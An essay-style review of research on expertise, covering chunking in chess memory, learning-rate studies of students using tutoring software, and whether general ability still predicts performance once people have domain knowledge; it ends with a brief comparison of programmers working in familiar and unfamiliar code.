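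In 1995, Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed a solution called long-term working memory. They argued that experts learn to put new information straight into long-term memory, along with cues for retrieving it quickly, much as SF did with his groups of digits. For chess, they suggested that masters have a mental structure corresponding to the 64 squares and can attach pieces to it. Gobet and Simon object in *Five Seconds or Sixty?* that if masters could quickly attach any piece to any square, they would find shuffled positions easy to remember, which they don't.

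Gobet and Simon prefer their own amendment, template theory. When a player repeatedly meets similar positions, the chunk for them can grow into a template, which has a fixed core and slots for details that vary. In one example from their computer program, the core contains 13 pieces that always stand on the same squares in that type of position. The slots hold details of the particular game, such as the white king on g1 and a rook on e1. With five slots filled, the template covers 18 pieces.

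The program, CHREST, takes eight seconds to create a new chunk, two seconds to add something to an existing one, and a quarter of a second to fill a slot in a template. A five-second look at a board is therefore too short to learn a new chunk, but long enough to recognise a template and fill several of its slots. A shuffled position almost never matches a template, so even a master has to rely on small chunks.

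To test these timings, Gobet and Simon showed 20 players chess positions for between one second and one minute. After one second, masters recalled about 70% of the pieces in real positions and Class A players about 25%. Class A players needed around 30 seconds to slightly exceed the masters' one-second score. The program's results were close to the players'. Gobet and Simon were testing their own theory, but they had taken the learning times from earlier research on how people memorise words, so they had less freedom to adjust the program to fit the results.

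Template theory also predicts fewer and larger chunks than Chase and Simon found. Their master seemed to recall nearly eight chunks per position and their beginner about five, although both should have had the same short-term memory capacity. Gobet and Simon's explanation is that players can pick up only about six chess pieces at once. A player recalling a larger chunk has to stop to fetch more pieces, and the pause looks like the start of a new chunk. Players who used a computer mouse recalled only three or four chunks, but larger ones. *Chunks in expert memory*, which compared the two methods directly, found that players usually replaced no more than three chunks.

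The two amendments differ on how the expert's memory is organised, but under both, an expert's knowledge works as extra memory within the field. This makes it harder to separate knowledge from raw mental capacity. A chess master who keeps track of a complicated position can in a sense hold more in mind at once, but only for chess, and an observer could reasonably mistake this for a larger memory in general.

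### How many patterns does a master know?

The usual estimate is that a chess master knows 50,000 chunks, about as many as the words a college-educated person knows. It dates from 1973, when Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote a program that recalled chess positions by recognising stored patterns, and estimated how many patterns it would need to recall positions as well as a master. They meant the figure only as an order of magnitude.

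Dennis Holding, a psychologist who was sceptical of the chunking theory, thought this number was too high. A pattern of white pieces and the same pattern in black might count as one chunk, which would halve the number. If a player can also recognise a pattern after it has moved a few squares, the number would be lower still.

Gobet and Simon (1996) tested Holding's idea with mirror images in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*. Flipping a position from left to right preserves all its attacks and defences, so if chunks record only how pieces relate to each other, players should remember the flipped version equally well. An early version of CHREST, whose chunks include the exact squares, recalled 65% of the pieces in normal positions and 53% in flipped ones. Swapping White's side of the board with Black's made little difference. Human players also found mirrored positions harder,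 which suggests that chunks are tied to particular squares. Gobet and Simon concluded that 50,000 chunks was about right, though they said players might also store some more general patterns.

The estimate is still very rough. In the simulations, recall rose with the logarithm of the number of chunks, so going from 5,000 to 50,000 chunks raised recall about as much as going from 500 to 5,000. A small error in recall therefore causes a large error in the estimated number of chunks. If doubling the number of chunks adds four percentage points to recall, a four-point error in a master's measured recall, or in the program's simulated recall, would make the estimate wrong by a factor of two. For *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, Gobet and Simon built a network of 300,000 chunks.

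A player who learns 50,000 chunks in ten years has to learn

50,000 / (10 × 365) ≈ 14 chunks a day.

The rate would be 7 chunks a day with Holding's first correction, and 82 a day with 300,000 chunks. Learning 50,000 chunks in 10,000 hours of practice means learning 5 an hour, or about 17 an hour for a master who needed only 3,000 hours. None of these rates requires a remarkable memory, and 14 chunks a day seems quite leisurely for somebody who studies chess for several hours a day.

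In fact it seems too leisurely. If a new chunk takes eight seconds to learn, as in CHREST, then 50,000 of them take about 111 hours, or roughly 1% of 10,000 hours. Even 300,000 would take only 667 hours. So if these figures are roughly right, mastery cannot be slow because of the time it takes to store patterns. Players also have to relearn what they forget, see each useful pattern often enough to pick it out from the useless ones, and learn what to do when it appears. DD's training suggests that becoming fast takes a lot of practice too.

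The logarithmic relationship between chunks and recall might also help to explain why extra practice brings less and less improvement. Each tenfold increase in chunks adds the same amount to recall, but if a player learns chunks at a steady rate, each increase takes ten times as many hours as the one before. Playing strength need not follow the same curve as recall.

### Remembering and playing

People can learn to remember chess positions without becoming good at chess. In *In search of templates*, two people who knew almost nothing about the game practised memorising positions for fifteen sessions. As they practised, they recalled more pieces, in larger chunks. But memorising positions could hardly have taught them what to do with a chain of pawns. Among real players, recall and skill go together because the same games and study improve both. A high recall score is therefore good evidence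 that someone is familiar with chess positions, but much weaker evidence that they can win from them.

The chunking theory also doesn't fully explain how experts think ahead. In 1982, Holding and Reynolds gave players partly random positions, in which familiar patterns were scarce. Stronger players remembered these positions no better than weaker ones after a short look, but they chose better moves when they had time to analyse. They seem to have been better at searching for a move or judging the results.

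That result doesn't rule out a role for patterns. Gobet and Simon note that when another researcher showed the same positions for a full minute, stronger players did remember them better, so perhaps they were finding some familiar structure as they looked. Even a strange starting position may lead to a more ordinary one after a few sensible moves. *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* proposes that templates help players search by letting them store positions quickly while looking ahead, think in terms of types of position as well as single moves, and refresh a mental picture that has started to fade.

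Chase and Simon never claimed that masters play without search, so the disagreement is mainly about how much of a master's advantage comes from search and how much from recognizing patterns. Experiments with people can't easily settle this, because researchers can't remove a grandmaster's ability to calculate while keeping their knowledge of patterns intact. Neural networks that play chess without search offer a cleaner test.

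### Why expertise doesn't travel

If experts mostly know a large number of specific patterns, they should lose their advantage when the patterns change, and they do. In a 1927 study, top chess masters beat other people on memory tests that involved chess material but not on other memory tests. Even small changes within chess can be enough. The psychologist Pertti Saariluoma cut chess positions into quarters and swapped two of them diagonally. Players remembered the pieces in the swapped quarters even less well than pieces in random positions, although only the pieces along the cuts had new neighbours. When he combined quarters from four different games but kept each quarter in its usual corner, players remembered the result about as well as a real position.

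Some knowledge transfers more easily than this. Reading and arithmetic are useful in almost every profession, and a physicist who moves into finance doesn't have to relearn calculus. The chess and digit studies tested skills that depend on quickly recognizing very specific material, so more probably carries over in fields that rely more on general principles.

SF's skill, at least, was limited to digits. He used the same brain for digits and consonants, so his advantage with digits had to come from what he had learned. But we can't tell from the experiment whether another student with the same coach and the same race times in memory would have needed 100 hours or 1,000 to get as far.

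## Do people learn at different speeds from the same starting point?

People who are very good at something did not necessarily learn it quickly. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced AI, says in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that people call a child intelligent for their capacity to learn, but an expert intelligent for their competence. AI developers routinely separate learning from competence, since they can train a system and then use it without further learning.

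Barnett applied the distinction to the argument about the village idiot and Einstein in his 2019 post *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*. Magnus Carlsen would beat Barnett at chess even while blindfolded. But Carlsen has played for several hours a day since he was five and Barnett has hardly played at all, so the win would be very little evidence about which of them learns faster.

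Barnett originally suggested that people with the same background knowledge and motivation learn new tasks at roughly equal rates, apart from differences caused by "broken parts" in their brains. He also thought that most people could learn calculus or programming. More than a year later, he no longer defended "roughly equal". He said that learning rates are highly unequal, but less so than people's performance on the tasks they have learned.

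A commenter on the post guessed instead that expert plumbers are all about equally competent, and that a bright plumber differs from a dull one mainly in how quickly they became an expert. Barnett replied that plumbing may have a low skill ceiling, unlike chess or Go.

Both could be right. Suppose one apprentice gains 10 points of skill a year and another gains 20, and that skill beyond 100 points makes no difference to the job. The faster apprentice reaches 100 points in five years and the slower one in ten, and after that they are equally good at the job. Without that ceiling, the faster one would have twice as much skill after ten years, or four times as much if they also practised twice as many hours. So performance can vary more or less than learning rates, depending on the task and on how much people practise. Barnett's weaker claim could be true in chess even if some people learn many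 times faster than others.

### Seven thousand students

The strong claim is older than Barnett's post. The educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom wrote in 1976 that most students become very similar in their rate of learning under favourable conditions, while a later National Academy of Sciences report said that high-ability students learn faster. According to *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023), neither gave evidence for its claim. Koedinger and his colleagues had set out to find the fast learners and study what made them fast.

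The study used 1.3 million answers from 6,946 students, collected by educational software in 27 datasets. The courses covered maths, science and languages, from late elementary school to college. Students usually had a lecture or some reading first, then practised on the software, which corrected their mistakes immediately and offered hints.

Koedinger and colleagues divided each course into small skills. To work out 30 − 2 × 8, for example, a student needs to know that multiplication comes before subtraction. Each problem step that uses a skill is one opportunity to practise it, and a step counts as correct only if the student gets it right on the first try without a hint.

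They then fitted a statistical model that separates where students start from how fast they improve. It measures performance in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of a correct answer. A 50% chance is 0 on this scale, 65% is about 0.62 and 80% is about 1.39. For a given student and skill, the model is a straight line:

log odds = (a + a_student + a_skill) + (b + b_student + b_skill) × T

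T is the number of times the student has practised the skill. The terms in the first bracket determine the starting level, and the terms in the second bracket determine the learning rate. The plain a and b are averages, and the other terms measure how far a particular student or skill differs from those averages.

The typical student started at 65% and gained 0.09 log odds per attempt, which would take them to about 67% on the next one. Koedinger and colleagues defined mastery as 80% correct, so the number of attempts a student needs is

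(1.39 − starting log odds) / learning rate.

A student at the 25th percentile of starting level began at 55.2%, or 0.21 log odds, and one at the 75th percentile began at 75.2%, or 1.11. If both learn at the average rate, the low starter needs (1.39 − 0.21)/0.09 ≈ 13 attempts and the high starter needs (1.39 − 1.11)/0.09 ≈ 3. (The published medians, which come from doing this separately for each dataset, are 13.1 and 3.7.)

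Differences in learning rate mattered much less. Among students who started at an average level, a slower learner at the 25th percentile needed 7.9 attempts to reach the level that a faster learner at the 75th percentile reached in 6.9.

Koedinger and colleagues concluded that anyone can learn anything they want, given good conditions and enough practice. They suspect that the students who started ahead had more practice before the course, perhaps by talking about fractions with a parent while making pancakes. They cite an earlier study of mental rotation in which adults started out faster than children. The two groups' learning curves matched, assuming the adults had about 2,000 more practice opportunities before the study. But nobody had counted the adults' earlier practice, and Koedinger and colleagues didn't know how much their own students had practiced before the course either.

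The basic result has held up in larger samples. *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"* (Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, 2024) fitted the same model to data from over 15,000 students on six maths topics. The difference between a faster and a slower learner ranged from under 5% to about 26% of the average rate, depending on the topic. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, which used 612,000 interactions with a college chemistry course, found that students' maths preparation strongly affected where they started but had almost no effect on how fast they learned.

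All three studies used teaching software, which may partly explain the result. Simpson and colleagues, who worked for the company that makes the software they studied, note that such programs give students hints and extra chances to practise. A student who would have been lost in an ordinary classroom gets help before falling behind, so the results may not apply to people who have to learn from a textbook, or to researchers working on unsolved problems.

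### When does learning start?

In the model, a student's starting level is their performance after the lecture or reading. Justin Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, objects that some students learn much more than others from the initial explanation. Suppose two students know equally little beforehand. One understands the lesson almost at once and starts practising at 75%, while the other only half follows it and starts at 55%. If they then need 3.5 and 13 attempts to reach 80%, the model gives them similar learning rates, 0.08 and 0.09, but most teachers would say the first student learned the topic far more quickly.

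Skycak gives an extreme example from his own teaching. He taught calculus to five students in an accelerated school programme, who each answered about 4,000 questions and averaged 3.6 out of 5 in a national exam. He also taught a boy he calls M for an hour a week, and M got a 5 after about 400 problems. But M had already spent three years talking about maths with Skycak every weekend, so he and the five students did not start level, and one gifted boy can't show how common such differences are. The objection to the model doesn't depend on M. Unless researchers test students before the lesson as well as after it, they can't tell how much of the starting level comes from what students already knew.

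### Ten attempts or three hundred

Another problem is that some students practised much more than others. Some tutoring programs move students on once they have mastered a skill, so fast learners contribute fewer attempts. Other students carry on long after they have stopped improving. In one dataset, the typical student practised a skill 5 times, and the longest sequence was 326 attempts.

Fitting a straight line to such data can hide differences in learning speed. Suppose Anna masters a skill in 5 attempts and Ben in 10, and both gain 2 log odds in total. Over the first 5 attempts, Anna gains 0.4 per attempt and Ben gains 0.2. If both continue to 100 attempts without improving further, each has gained an average of 0.02 per attempt, and they appear to learn at the same rate.

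Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) checked how much this matters in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* by refitting the model to 26 of the 27 datasets. In the 20 datasets where they could keep only each student's first ten attempts at a skill, doing so raised the SD of learning rates by a median of 118% and hardly changed the SD of starting levels. Learning rates also varied more in short practice sequences than in long ones in all nine datasets where they compared the two.

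The original figures also understate the spread because the model pulls a student's estimated learning rate towards the average when the student has given only a few answers, treating an unusually fast or slow rate as partly luck. This is sensible for judging one student, but it makes students look more alike than they are. The effect is large in a dataset with 7 answers per student and very small in one with 1,787. Lee and colleagues avoided it by using the model's estimate of the spread in the whole population instead of the estimates for individual students.

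The table shows roughly how these choices affect the ratio between faster and slower learners. It combines medians from different datasets, and the last column assumes that the logarithm of the learning rate follows a bell curve.

| Basis of the estimate | 75th percentile compared with 25th | 99th percentile compared with 1st |
|---|---|---|
| Koedinger and colleagues, estimates for individual students | 1.2 times as fast | 2 times |
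| Lee and colleagues, population spread, all attempts | 1.5 times | 4 times |
| Lee and colleagues, population spread, first ten attempts | 1.8 times | 8 times |

(Skycak puts the first ratio at 2, which is hard to square with the published medians.)

Lee and colleagues stress that their results don't show that students learn at very different rates, since the first ten attempts may not be the right ones to use. But even when learning rates look "astonishingly" similar in the middle of a class, the fastest students may still learn several times faster than the slowest. The students had also all qualified for the same courses, so learning rates probably vary more in the general population.

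Even a perfect estimate would apply only to very small pieces of learning. The model also measures practice in attempts rather than minutes, so a student who takes twice as long over every problem can have the same learning rate as everyone else. Koedinger and colleagues write that their results suggest anyone who practises enough under good conditions will master advanced calculus. That claim goes well beyond their data, which cover single skills that students had usually just been taught.

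### What does general ability add?

In longer courses, people with higher general ability usually do better. A 1998 review by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated a correlation of 0.56 between general ability and performance in job training, after correcting for measurement error and for the narrow range of ability among people who had been hired. However, performance here means the level trainees reached, and some of the abler trainees may have known more when they arrived.

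The psychologist Phillip Ackerman proposed in 1988 that different abilities matter at different stages of practice. At first, people have to understand the instructions and work out a strategy, so general ability matters most. Once they know what to do, their performance depends more on how quickly they can make simple comparisons, such as spotting whether two symbols match. Eventually they do the task almost automatically, and they differ mainly in the speed and accuracy of their movements.

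Ackerman's account applies to consistent tasks such as typing, where the same situation always calls for the same response. If a task keeps presenting new problems, people have to work out what to do each time, so general ability should continue to matter. Most professions include both kinds of work. A surgeon ties the same knots for decades but also operates on patients with unusual anatomy.

This could explain why general ability predicts success in training while learning rates in the software look so similar. Koedinger's students had usually been through a lesson before the practice used to measure their learning rates. If Ackerman is right, general ability would already have had much of its effect by then, and that effect would appear as a higher starting level.

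### Does knowledge speed up learning?

Prior knowledge could also make people learn faster. A chess player who knows more patterns can take in a new position more easily, and a chemist who knows more chemistry should likewise find a new paper easier to take in. If so, learners who start ahead should get further ahead.

*Domain-Specific Prior Knowledge and Learning* (Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues, 2021) combined 493 studies with a total of 126,050 participants. What people knew before a period of learning correlated at 0.53 with what they knew afterwards. Such correlations are not evidence that knowledge helps people learn, though many researchers had taken them that way. If everyone in a class learns exactly ten new facts, or none, those who knew most at the start will still know most at the end, and the correlation will be perfect.

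The better test is whether prior knowledge predicts how much people gain. Someone who starts at 80% on a test has less room to improve than someone who starts at 0%, so Simonsmeier and colleagues divided each gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (final score − first score) / (maximum score − first score)

By this measure, going from 80% to 90% counts the same as going from 0% to 50%. The average correlation between prior knowledge and normalised gain was −0.06, which was not significantly different from zero. The correlation with raw gain was −0.26, partly because people who started with high scores had less room to improve. Luck also makes these correlations more negative, since someone who guessed well on the first test tends to improve less on the second.

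Prior knowledge can still matter even though the average correlation is near zero. The results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from −0.69 to 0.62. Learners who already knew more gained more when the teaching included written material (a correlation of 0.22), perhaps because a text can't give a lost reader another explanation. Brod (2021) argues in *Toward an understanding of when prior knowledge helps or hinders learning* that knowledge helps reliably only if the learner thinks to use it and it is both relevant to the new material and consistent with it. In one study, football experts memorised lists of animals that were also the names of teams. They falsely remembered more animals than non-experts did, because other team names came to mind.

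Intelligence explains little of the link between earlier and later knowledge. In the 45 studies where Simonsmeier and colleagues could control for it, the correlation fell only from 0.52 to 0.48. But intelligence could have helped people acquire the knowledge they had at the first test, and controlling for intelligence can't show how fast they acquired it.

Most of these studies probably compared people who already knew enough to follow the lessons. Someone who can't do algebra will learn almost nothing from a calculus course, but once a student knows enough algebra, knowing more may not help much. Prior knowledge would then be essential for becoming an expert but still a poor predictor of how much each student in a class gains.

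### How small differences grow

A small difference in learning rate can become a large difference in knowledge because expertise takes so long to acquire. If one person learns 1.2 facts in the time another learns 1, the ratio between them stays at 1.2, but the gap grows from 20 facts when the slower learner has learned 100 to 2,000 facts when the slower learner has learned 10,000.

The ratio between two learners' knowledge grows if knowledge speeds up learning. Suppose each person's knowledge grows in proportion to what they already know, and one person's growth rate is 20% higher. When the slower learner's knowledge has grown tenfold, the faster learner's has grown by a factor of 10^1.2, or about 16. When the slower learner's has grown 100-fold, the faster learner's has grown about 251-fold, so the faster learner knows about 2.5 times as much as the slower one. The meta-analysis suggests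 that learning doesn't usually work this way within a single course, but it may across several years if each course depends on the last.

Schools can produce a similar effect by teaching everyone at the same pace. A student who hasn't quite mastered fractions when the class moves on will start algebra behind, and the model would record this as a low starting level. In Koedinger's data, the 25th and 75th percentiles differed by 0.018 log odds per attempt in learning rate and by 0.83 log odds in starting level. If two students started at the same level but learned at those two rates, the faster one would take 0.83/0.018 ≈ 46 attempts to build a lead as large as the difference in starting level. That is more attempts than most students make at one skill, but few compared with the practice they get over years of school. If gains carry over from one topic to the next, some of what looks like a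 lack of earlier opportunity could come from slower learning. Lee and colleagues call this cumulative advantage, and say that it fits both their results and the original ones.

Diminishing returns, by contrast, limit the advantage of learning faster. If performance rises with the logarithm of what a person has learned, as recall did in the chess simulations, someone who learns 20% faster keeps a fixed lead over a rival who practises for the same number of hours. The rival can catch up by practising 20% longer. But faster learners may also practise more, as Sternberg suggested. Someone who learns 1.2 times as fast and practises twice as much will learn 2.4 times as much, so the slower learner would need 2.4 times their original hours to catch up.

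## Does general ability still matter once people have the knowledge?

Ericsson accepted that general ability helps beginners, but argued in 2014 that experts' acquired skills gradually weaken, and may even eliminate, the link between general ability and performance. Psychologists call this the circumvention hypothesis, because the idea is that knowledge lets people get round the limits of their basic abilities. For example, SF, the student in the digit experiment, got round the limit of his short-term memory by coding digits as running times.

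An equation makes the hypothesis easier to test:

performance = a × knowledge + b × ability − c × knowledge × ability

One more unit of ability raises performance by b − c × knowledge. If c is zero, ability helps experts as much as it helps novices. If c is positive, ability helps less as people learn more, and it stops helping once knowledge reaches b/c.

Hambrick, Libarkin and colleagues (2012), in *A Test of the Circumvention-of-Limits Hypothesis in Scientific Problem Solving*, measured the spatial ability and geological knowledge of 67 people, from novices to experienced geologists. The participants then had to work out and map the structure of the rock beneath part of the Tobacco Root Mountains in Montana. Spatial ability predicted the accuracy of their maps only among those who knew little geology. Perhaps an experienced geologist recognises a fold from a few outcrops, while a novice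 has to imagine the whole shape in three dimensions.

### Chess and Go

Chess has attracted more of this research than any other game. In *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants and found an average correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and various cognitive abilities. They later discovered that they had misapplied a statistical formula, and their 2018 correction lowered the average to 0.22, which means ability explained about 5% of the variance in chess skill.

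The correlation between reasoning ability and chess skill was 0.32 among unranked players (0.33 corrected) and 0.14 among ranked ones (0.10 corrected). It was 0.32 in samples of children and teenagers and 0.11 in samples of adults. Ability seems to matter less among stronger players, as Ericsson would expect.

The comparison mixes up age, skill and how skill was measured. All the adults were ranked and most of the young players were not, so the difference could be due to age instead of skill. The studies used ratings to measure the skill of ranked players, but nearly always used a written chess test for unranked ones. A chess test is more like an IQ test than a tournament is, which might by itself raise the correlation. Among ranked players only, the correlation was 0.27 for the young and 0.11 for adults, but there were too few studies to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

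A narrow range of skill can also shrink a correlation. The ranked samples had an average SD of 148 Elo points, compared with 200 in the rating system as a whole. The standard correction for this raises a correlation of 0.10 only to about 0.13, and the system's SD would have to be over 500 points to raise it to 0.33. So the narrow range probably isn't the main reason for the difference, though age and the type of test might be.

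Small samples can also change the average correlation. Between full-scale IQ and chess skill, it was 0.10 in the original analysis, but it rose to 0.24 when Burgoyne and colleagues left out a single group of elite young players, whose correlation was −0.51. Selection may explain the negative correlation, because a child with a modest IQ who still makes it into an elite group has probably practised more than the others.

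Go provides some evidence against the hypothesis that general ability matters less once people have the knowledge. *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) describes a study of 263 Go players who had to choose the best move in unfamiliar positions. Reasoning ability correlated with how well they chose at 0.21 among beginners, 0.33 among intermediate players, 0.27 among experts and 0.18 among professionals, with no significant differences between the groups. But reasoning ability hardly correlated with the players' ranks within each group, possibly because strong players can steer real games towards familiar positions, where knowledge is more useful.

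### Does practice do more for the intelligent?

Intelligence might even make practice more valuable, in which case c would be negative. In *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development throughout the life span*, Vaci, Edelsbrunner and Stern (2019) followed 90 Austrian tournament chess players through their careers, using ratings from 1994 to 2016. They found that more intelligent players improved faster with the same amount of practice, reached a higher peak and declined less in old age. Numerical intelligence helped most, according to the University of Graz, perhaps because players use it to calculate moves.

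In *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?* (2022), the statistician Bruno Wiesend disputes the analysis. Wiesend points out that each player contributed about 20 ratings, and says the model treated these as if they came from different people. That would make 90 players look like about 1,800 and greatly exaggerate how certain the results are.

Wiesend tried the same model on 90 German players. At first, playing more games seemed to improve their ratings throughout life. When he gave each player a separate curve, the benefit disappeared in adulthood. He had no IQ scores for these players, so he couldn't check whether the effect of intelligence would change too. The journal that published the original study rejected his critique and decided the paper needed no changes.

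Wiesend also objects that the players took the intelligence tests only once and that the study counted only tournament games as practice. The single test is the smaller problem, since people's IQ relative to others their age is fairly stable. Counting only games is more serious because many players improve mainly by studying, and the more intelligent players may have studied more. Until someone reanalyses the original data, the study is weak evidence that intelligence multiplies the benefit of practice.

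### Reading music at sight

Pianists who sight-read play a piece they have never seen before, so they can't rely on having learned it. In *Deliberate Practice Is Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Meinz and Hambrick (2010) measured pianists' practice and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The 57 pianists had practised for between 260 and more than 31,000 hours, according to the Association for Psychological Science.

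Practice explained 45% of the variance in pianists' sight-reading, and working memory explained another 7.4%. Because the two were almost uncorrelated, the square root of each share is roughly its correlation with sight-reading. On average, a pianist one SD above the mean in practice would sight-read about 0.67 SDs better than the mean, and a pianist one SD above the mean in working memory about 0.27 SDs better.

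Meinz and Hambrick found no sign that working memory mattered less to the pianists who had practised more, but their sample of 57 could easily have missed a moderate decline in its importance. In a separate study of 52 piano majors, who were much more alike in skill, working memory correlated with sight-reading at 0.26. This correlation just missed statistical significance, but it is almost the same as the 0.27 in Meinz and Hambrick's study.

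Hambrick and colleagues list 15 studies that tested the hypothesis that expertise reduces the effect of ability. Three supported it, ten did not, and two were mixed or unclear. Many of the ten were very small, so they are weak evidence against the hypothesis. One compared 27 dental students with 12 trainee surgeons and 8 senior ones. In another, spatial ability correlated with surgical skill at 0.39 among 48 less experienced surgeons and 0.02 among 45 more experienced ones. Hambrick and colleagues count this study as not supporting the hypothesis because the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.067). They agree that studies like these don't justify a firm conclusion either way.

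### Ability at work

Employers and armies have tested far more people. In the 1980s, the US military gave hands-on job-performance tests to personnel who had also taken a test of verbal and mathematical ability. Hambrick and colleagues reanalysed the results for 10,088 people in 31 jobs.

| Time in service | Correlation between ability and job performance |
|---|---|
| Up to 12 months | 0.34 |
| 13–24 months | 0.21 |
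| 25–36 months | 0.19 |
| 37 months or more | 0.22 |

Ability's predictive power fell somewhat after the first year and then held steady. An earlier analysis of the same project divided people into four ability groups. The top group led the bottom one by about one SD in the first year and by 0.5 to 0.6 SDs after that. Even with more than three years' experience, the bottom group had not reached the top group's starting level.

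Hambrick and colleagues also fitted an equation like the one above to all the data, using the logarithm of experience in place of knowledge. For someone with average experience, each additional percentile point on the ability test raised predicted job performance by 0.096 points. This gain shrank by 0.052 with each tenfold increase in experience, so doubling experience from the average reduced it by 0.052 × log₁₀(2) ≈ 0.016, or about 16%. The gain would reach zero only at 10^(0.096/0.052) ≈ 70 times the average experience. Most of these people had served for two years or less, so gaining that much experience would take about a century.

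That extrapolation is too long to take literally. The people with three years' service were also not the same people as those with one, and some of the weakest may have left. But the relationship also persisted among civilians. Ability still correlated at 0.20 with supervisors' ratings among workers with more than ten years' experience.

### From ability to knowledge to performance

Ability could keep predicting performance because able people learn more about their jobs. The psychologist John Hunter proposed this explanation in 1983. Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge developed it in *Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge* (1986), using data on 1,474 people. They used path analysis, in which researchers draw arrows from causes to effects and estimate the strength of each arrow. The strength of an indirect route is the product of the strengths of the arrows along it.

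In these data, ability and job knowledge correlated at 0.46. Suppose that one SD more knowledge improves performance by 0.7 SDs. One SD more ability would then improve performance by 0.46 × 0.7 ≈ 0.32 SDs through knowledge alone. If the total correlation between ability and performance is 0.4, only 0.08 is left for everything else that ability does. (The 0.7 is invented, but Schmidt and colleagues did find that knowledge had the strongest effect on hands-on performance and that most of ability's effect went through it.)

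The military results compare people with the same amount of experience, who may know very different amounts. After three years, a fast learner will know more than a slow one and will probably do the job better, even if ability adds nothing beyond that knowledge. Ericsson could therefore be nearly right about people who know the same things, but wrong about people who have only spent the same time on the job.

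To separate the effects of knowledge and general ability, researchers have to measure knowledge directly. In *The Impact of Job Knowledge in the Cognitive Ability-Performance Relationship*, 200 students took tests of ability and job knowledge and then ran a simulated truck-dispatching office. Knowledge predicted their performance better than ability did, and ability seemed to affect performance through knowledge. In a study of poker skill among 155 students, however, working memory still mattered after accounting for knowledge. Knowledge explained about 36% of the variance in skill, and working memory explained another 7%. Working memory helped knowledgeable players as much as the others.

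The difference may come from the tasks. Truck dispatchers can probably make most decisions by knowing the rules and routes, whereas poker players and musicians have to keep track of new information with every hand or unfamiliar score. Ackerman's account of practice similarly predicts that general ability should continue to matter in tasks that keep presenting new problems.

Path analysis has a weakness here, because it assumes which variables cause which. A written test of job knowledge also rewards people who read carefully and reason well, so some of the effect that researchers credit to knowledge may be due to ability.

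### How strongly does ability predict job performance?

Since 1998, psychologists have more than halved their estimate of the overall correlation between general ability and job performance. Schmidt and Hunter put it at 0.51 that year, and Paul Sackett and colleagues revised it to 0.31 in 2022, using the same kind of twentieth-century data. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Sackett and colleagues, 2023) included only studies from this century, with 40,740 people in 153 samples, and found a correlation of 0.22. By these three estimates, ability explains 26%, 10% and 5% of the variance in job performance, respectively.

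Much of the first reduction comes from revising the correction for range restriction. Schmidt and Hunter had raised the correlations because people who are hired vary less in ability than applicants do. Sackett and colleagues argued that this correction was far too large for most of the studies, which had tested current employees rather than applicants. The raw correlation in the newer data is only 0.16.

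Defenders of the older view reply that supervisors' ratings measure performance poorly. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* gives general mental ability's average correlation as 0.49 with hands-on tests and 0.27 with supervisors' ratings. Sackett and colleagues say hands-on tests show what people can do at their best, while ratings reflect what they usually do. Usual performance matters to employers, but hands-on tests are the better guide to what people are capable of once trained, so for that question 0.22 is probably too low.

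Knowledge may matter more than general ability, even by the lower estimates. In the 2022 revision, job knowledge tests had a correlation of 0.40 with job performance, compared with 0.31 for general ability, according to SIOP's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*.

### The most able one percent

If ability stopped mattering above some threshold, differences in ability should matter little among exceptionally bright people. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the 1970s, was designed to follow such people for 50 years. Its researchers gave the SAT, a college entrance exam, to gifted children aged 13 or younger and tracked more than 2,300 who scored in the top 1% for their age. Most 13-year-olds haven't been taught much of the mathematics on the exam, so they have to work out more of it for themselves than older students do.

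Within that top 1%, participants at the 99.9th percentile were about five times as likely as those at the 99.1st to have published in a scientific or technical journal as adults, and about three times as likely to hold a patent. On a bell curve, these two percentiles are only about 0.7 SDs, or 11 IQ points, apart.

The higher group can be five times as likely to publish a paper even when most of the variation in who publishes comes from things other than ability. Suppose 2% of the lower group and 10% of the higher group publish. If the groups are equally large, ability explains only about 3% of the variance in who publishes, and 90% of the higher group never publish.

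Studies of people who are already scientists find much weaker links. Among 6,300 people with PhDs, the correlation between ability in high school and later citations was between 0.04 and 0.10. A large meta-analysis of the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants, found that scores on the general test had a corrected correlation of 0.10 with research output, compared with 0.21 for scores on the test of subject knowledge.

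These results are compatible with the long-term study, because that study counts anyone who became a lawyer or a banker as someone who did not publish. The high scorers may have published more partly because more of them became scientists. So the study is good evidence against a threshold above which more ability stops making a difference to people's lives, but it doesn't test the circumvention hypothesis. The researchers measured ability before the participants had become experts in anything, and ability could have affected their later achievements only by affecting what they learned.

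### Good programmers, unfamiliar code

Comparing capable people who differ mainly in what they know can also show how much knowledge matters. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks, made a small comparison of this kind for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own software repositories to complete real issues from those repositories.

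Unlike the usual novices, the contractors were skilled programmers, but they didn't know how this software was organised or why. A maintainer who already knows where a bug must be can fix it in minutes. METR tested only a handful of issues and did not match the two groups for ability, so the maintainers may also have been better programmers. Still, ability probably doesn't explain most of a gap that large between professionals. The maintainers would presumably lose most of their lead in somebody else's repository.

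AI agents' success on these issues tracked the contractors' times more closely than the maintainers'. An AI system that takes as long as a contractor may therefore look much less impressive to people who know the code well, even if it programs as competently as they do.

### Borrowed expertise

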